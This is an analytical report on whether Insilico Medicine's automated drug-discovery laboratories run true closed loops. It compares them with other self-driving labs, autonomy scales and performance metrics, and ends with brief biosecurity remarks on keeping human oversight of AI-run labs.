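Life Star 1 most likely had automated stations and transport between them, but did not routinely run a closed loop before 2026. Insilico was criticizing automated laboratories in general, and it had a reason to make older ones look bad because it was promoting a new product. Still, Life Star 1 is the one it knows best. If a closed loop had been running there for three years, Insilico could have presented LabClaw as an improvement to it and shown what the loop had already found. The criticism also fits the study by Tang and colleagues, who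 reported no updated model.

Results may still have reached the AI more slowly, with scientists passing them on and programmers retraining the models from time to time. Insilico still describes its feedback in roughly these terms, attributing the "real-time feedback loops" in Pharma.AI to the software's close integration with its biology and chemistry teams and listing drug projects and partnerships as the sources of the data. Such a loop can work well, and Insilico nominated nine preclinical candidates between January and August 2026, but the loop does not depend on a robotic laboratory.

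LabClaw closes the loop if the agents use the new ranking to choose the next experiment, even if a person approves each round. If the process ends with a list for a scientist to read, it is automated data analysis. Either would fall short of the 2022 plan to retrain the model on the results. Retraining could improve predictions about untested targets, whereas re-ranking 20 targets only improves what Insilico knows about those targets.

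## How it compares with other self-driving laboratories

Closed-loop laboratories existed decades before Life Star 1. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) dates the first published one for improving chemical reactions to 1988. Its robotic arm handled the materials, an instrument tracked the reaction, and the system changed the amount of one ingredient or the reaction time to get more product.

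### From Adam and Eve to Suzhou

The first self-driving laboratory in biology was Adam, a robot that Ross King's team at Aberystwyth University and the University of Cambridge reported in 2009. Yeast makes some enzymes whose genes nobody had identified. Adam guessed which genes were responsible, grew yeast strains that lacked particular genes, and used the growth measurements to plan its next experiments. It found three genes for an enzyme that helps to make lysine, an amino acid. Scientists later confirmed Adam's conclusions by hand, as Fox and Martens recount in *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* (2026). Adam's reasoning relied on a detailed model of yeast metabolism that people had given it.

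King's next robot, Eve, moved into drug discovery in 2015. Eve tested a small part of a compound library, learned which chemical structures tended to work, and chose the next batch accordingly. It found that an anticancer compound might also work against malaria.

By 2022 scientists could also rent an automated laboratory. Companies such as Emerald Cloud Lab run experiments that subscribers send in as code, and technicians do the steps that are too awkward to automate. Also in 2022, a research team reported that a robot with humanoid arms had tested 143 ways of growing retinal cells over 111 days without contaminating them. Software chose each batch of conditions, and production of the cells rose by 88%.

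Life Star 1 was therefore less new than its publicity implied. The "sixth-generation" label rested on AI choosing the target and designing the experiment, but Adam had chosen its own genes and designed its own experiments 13 years earlier. Life Star 1 was new in the breadth of its plan. Adam was limited to yeast metabolism, whereas PandaOmics ranks targets for many human diseases, and Insilico put screening, imaging and sequencing in one building to test them. That makes the project more ambitious than Adam, but it also makes it harder to automate the full cycle of choosing a target, testing it and using the results to plan the next experiment.

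### Where the two laboratories fall on a scale of autonomy

Several groups have adapted the car industry's levels of self-driving to laboratories. Tobias and Wahab describe one such scale:

| Level | What the laboratory does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machines help with set tasks | Liquid-handling robots |
| 2 | Software also does some of the thinking, such as writing a protocol | Aquarium, a workflow planner |
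| 3 | The system tests hypotheses that people supply and learns from the results; people step in only when something goes wrong | A mobile robot that searched for catalysts |
| 4 | The system also revises the hypotheses as results come in | Adam, Eve |
| 5 | People set only the broad goal | None yet |

Level numbers mean little unless the scale is named. Fox and Martens give Level 3 to a remotely operated laboratory where people still direct the research, and reserve Level 4 for closed loops.

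The rentosertib study puts Life Star 1 at Level 2 on Tobias and Wahab's scale, because software supplied part of the idea but people formed the hypothesis and chose the experiments. Insilico may have run a closed loop at Life Star 1 without describing it, which would raise the laboratory to Level 3.

Life Star 2 is harder to classify. As described, LabClaw's cycle of planning, testing and re-ranking covers most of what Level 4 requires. A person has to approve the work, but that shouldn't count against Insilico, since Tobias and Wahab want people to approve every plan in an autonomous laboratory. However, Insilico has not shown a second round in which the new ranking determined what the machines did next. Tobias and Wahab are a little inconsistent about whether Level 3 requires this. They ask for at least one complete cycle in their summary of the level but expect several in their fuller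 description. The anti-ageing example might qualify under the summary, but under the fuller description Life Star 2 stays at Level 2 until Insilico publishes more.

Level 2 is ordinary. Hung, Yager and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous laboratories for accelerated materials discovery*, used a similar scale and found that most laboratories in their field were at Levels 0 to 2 and a few were at Level 3. Fox and Martens warn against treating the levels as grades, because a reliable Level 2 laboratory can be more useful than a fragile Level 4 one.

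### The performance figures Insilico has not published

A laboratory's level does not measure how well it works. *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* (Volk and Abolhasani, 2024) proposes seven measures for chemistry and materials laboratories. Most of these measures would suit biology too.

The first point of comparison between self-driving laboratories is their degree of autonomy. In a piecewise system, software picks the experiments, but a person carries data and instructions between the software and the machines. In a semi-closed loop, the software and machines communicate directly, but a person still has to carry out a step in each round, such as taking a measurement. A closed loop runs without human intervention. A self-motivated system, which nobody has built, would also set its own goals.

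Operational lifetime is how long the laboratory can keep running, with and without human help. Volk and Abolhasani give the example of one of their own chemical reactors, which could run for a month if someone replaced an ingredient every two days because it spoiled, so its unassisted lifetime was two days. Throughput is the number of experiments or measurements in a given time, and they also want both the theoretical and actual figures for it. One of their systems could take 1,200 measurements an hour but took about 100 in practice because the reactions were slow.

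Precision is how closely repeats of the same experiment agree. Material usage is what each experiment consumes, and accessible parameter space is the range of conditions the equipment can test. The last measure, optimisation efficiency, is how quickly the software finds good results. When no better comparison is available, Volk and Abolhasani suggest checking that the software outperforms choosing experiments at random.

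Insilico seems to have published no figures for the lifetime, throughput, precision, material usage or optimisation efficiency of either laboratory. LabClaw's 20 workflow steps give a rough idea of the parameter space. The rentosertib study does not reach even the piecewise stage of autonomy.

Optimisation efficiency is the hardest of these to apply to a laboratory that validates targets, though Insilico could compare PandaOmics' choices with randomly chosen genes. Lifetime and throughput should be easy to report, since the machines presumably log when they start, stop and fail, and publishing those figures would reveal nothing about Insilico's drugs.

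### Laboratories with results from repeated cycles

The best recent comparison in biology comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs an automated cloud laboratory in Boston. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes a six-month project in which the language model GPT-5 chose experiments to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without living cells. Scientists break open bacteria, keep the contents, and add DNA and a mixture of chemicals. The bacterial machinery then uses the DNA to make the protein. There are a huge number of possible recipes, and each gets a simple score, the cost of a gram of protein.

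In each round, GPT-5 designed plates of recipes, and software rejected any that broke the laboratory's rules. The machines mixed and incubated the rest, and the results went back to GPT-5. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested 29,527 recipes on 480 plates. The cheapest recipe made a fluorescent test protein for US$422 a gram, compared with US$698 for the best earlier recipe. It also produced 27% more of the protein per litre.

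Besides loading the machines, Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instrument protocols. In the first round, repeats of the same recipe could vary by more than 40%, so the staff reformulated several ingredients and reduced the typical variation to 17%. After the third round, they improved the bacterial extract and the DNA. At about the same time, they gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous record. Results then improved sharply, but with so many changes at once, it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-5.

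The US$422 figure also needs some care because it comes from follow-up tests that people ran by hand in small tubes, and Smith and colleagues compare it with the earlier group's published result, not with a new test of the old recipe. When they tried one of their recipes on 12 other proteins, it made only six in amounts visible with a standard method. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes the results as measurable and the limitations as significant, which seems fair. Still, Insilico has published nothing comparable to this loop. Smith and colleagues documented six rounds, with a lower cost after each one, and reported serious design flaws in two of the 480 plates.

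In materials science, the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic powders. People supply a list of target compounds, and software proposes up to five recipes for each, based partly on the scientific literature. Robots mix and heat the ingredients, X-ray measurements show what has formed, and the software uses the results to look for better recipes. Tobias and Wahab give its success rate as 71% to 74% of the targets. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, an AI agent at the A-Lab interprets results and proposes what to do next. If something breaks at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix it remotely.

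MicroCycle, which the drug company Novartis reported in 2024, is closer to Insilico's business. It makes, purifies and tests new compounds, then chooses which to make next. Life Star 1 has no synthesis step. Tobias and Wahab place MicroCycle at Level 4 and think it may be the best of its kind. However, its tests are chemical and biochemical, while Insilico built Life Star 1 mainly to study disease in living cells.

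Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University also opened an AI laboratory in Suzhou, for chemistry and materials, on 28 January 2026. *AI-Robotic Scientist Lab opens* (2026) describes a closed loop from hypothesis to data analysis, round-the-clock experiments and a simulation for testing plans in advance. Students are to use the laboratory for their research projects. The university's announcement, like Insilico's in 2022, reports no experimental results.

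### Why living cells make the loop harder to close

Experiments on cells are slow. The robot that grew retinal cells tested a little over one condition a day, while the mobile robot in the table above, which searched for catalysts that produce hydrogen from water, ran 688 experiments in eight days, or 86 a day. A biology laboratory can fill more plates at once, but each round still takes as long. At eight weeks each, experiments like the one on rentosertib allow about six rounds a year. Machines also risk contaminating the cells every time they open a plate to feed them.

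Measurements from cells are also noisy, and noise misleads the software that chooses the next experiment. In a simulation by Volk and Abolhasani, adding random error to the results made an algorithm slower to find the best conditions. They argue that collecting more data often cannot make up for imprecise experiments. Smith and colleagues had trouble with noise even without living cells. Living cells add more sources of variation, such as how crowded they are and how many times they have divided.

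The third difficulty is deciding what to aim for. Most self-driving laboratories are used to raise or lower a number, such as the yield of a reaction, and standard algorithms do this well. Tobias and Wahab suggest that such problems are less common in biology, and that this may be partly why it has fewer self-driving laboratories. No single number shows whether a protein drives a disease. In the rentosertib study, the signs of senescence did not all change together, and an algorithm set only to reduce the number of blue cells might have chosen ABT-263, which kills them. Someone has to decide how much each measurement matters, and this is a large part of the science.

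Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing a task that is more like chemistry. SAMPLE, a 2024 project from the University of Wisconsin, used software and a cloud laboratory to find enzymes that stay stable at temperatures at least 12°C higher than the originals can withstand. Like the GPT-5 project, it made its proteins without living cells. Insilico took on a harder problem, but that only partly excuses the lack of a documented closed loop, because the retinal-cell project closed one with mammalian cells in the year Life Star 1 opened.

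### What Insilico's own authors call automated

Zhavoronkov has described the remaining gaps himself. In *From Prompt to Drug*, an article in *ACS Central Science*, Zhavoronkov, Gennert and Shi (2026) imagine a scientist typing a request for a lung fibrosis drug. AI would then choose the target, design the molecule, have robots make and test it, and plan the clinical trial. The authors come from Insilico and the drug company Eli Lilly, so they have an incentive to be optimistic.

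They write that AI-controlled versions of every stage before clinical trials are already in development, on sale or in use somewhere. Software can propose targets, design molecules and plan how to make them, and robots have made and tested simple drug-like compounds. The vision is to join these stages. At present, separate teams run them with incompatible software, and AI agents can carry out research only within predefined tasks. Robots also struggle with many chemical reactions, including those that air or moisture would spoil, and cannot yet handle more complex drugs or tests on miniature organs. In its release about the article, Insilico Medicine (2026) calls linking the steps "the next frontier".

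Zhavoronkov and colleagues write that Insilico's "autonomous preclinical laboratory facilities" have produced insights into anti-ageing drugs, presumably meaning the rentosertib study, which was less autonomous than that description suggests. Their examples of AI controlling an experimental loop are ChemAgents and Synbot, two chemistry systems from other groups. They also write that the time is ripe to build closed-loop preclinical laboratories "from the ground up", although Insilico announced one in 2022. They may have meant a laboratory that also makes molecules, and their article came out three months before LabClaw. Even so, they don't mention a closed loop in Suzhou, which adds to the evidence that Life Star 1 did not have one.

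According to the paper, people will still have to supervise such systems for now, with the power to pause, change or veto the AI's decisions. Insilico's own early tools sometimes proposed molecules that chemists could not make.

### Biological security

Researchers who write about security also want human control, because AI-run and remotely operated laboratories make experiments, including harmful ones, easier to carry out and may leave fewer knowledgeable people watching. Working with small quantities offers limited protection in biology, because an escaped organism can multiply. Tobias and Wahab recommend that responsible people approve every plan, that the system block later changes to it, and that a supervisor be able to stop any experiment. Fox and Martens add that remote laboratories should vet their users and screen protocols and genetic sequences before running anything. Neither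 pair appears to name Insilico. LabClaw's human approvals fit this advice, as long as the person approving a plan checks it for hazards as well as for scientific sense.
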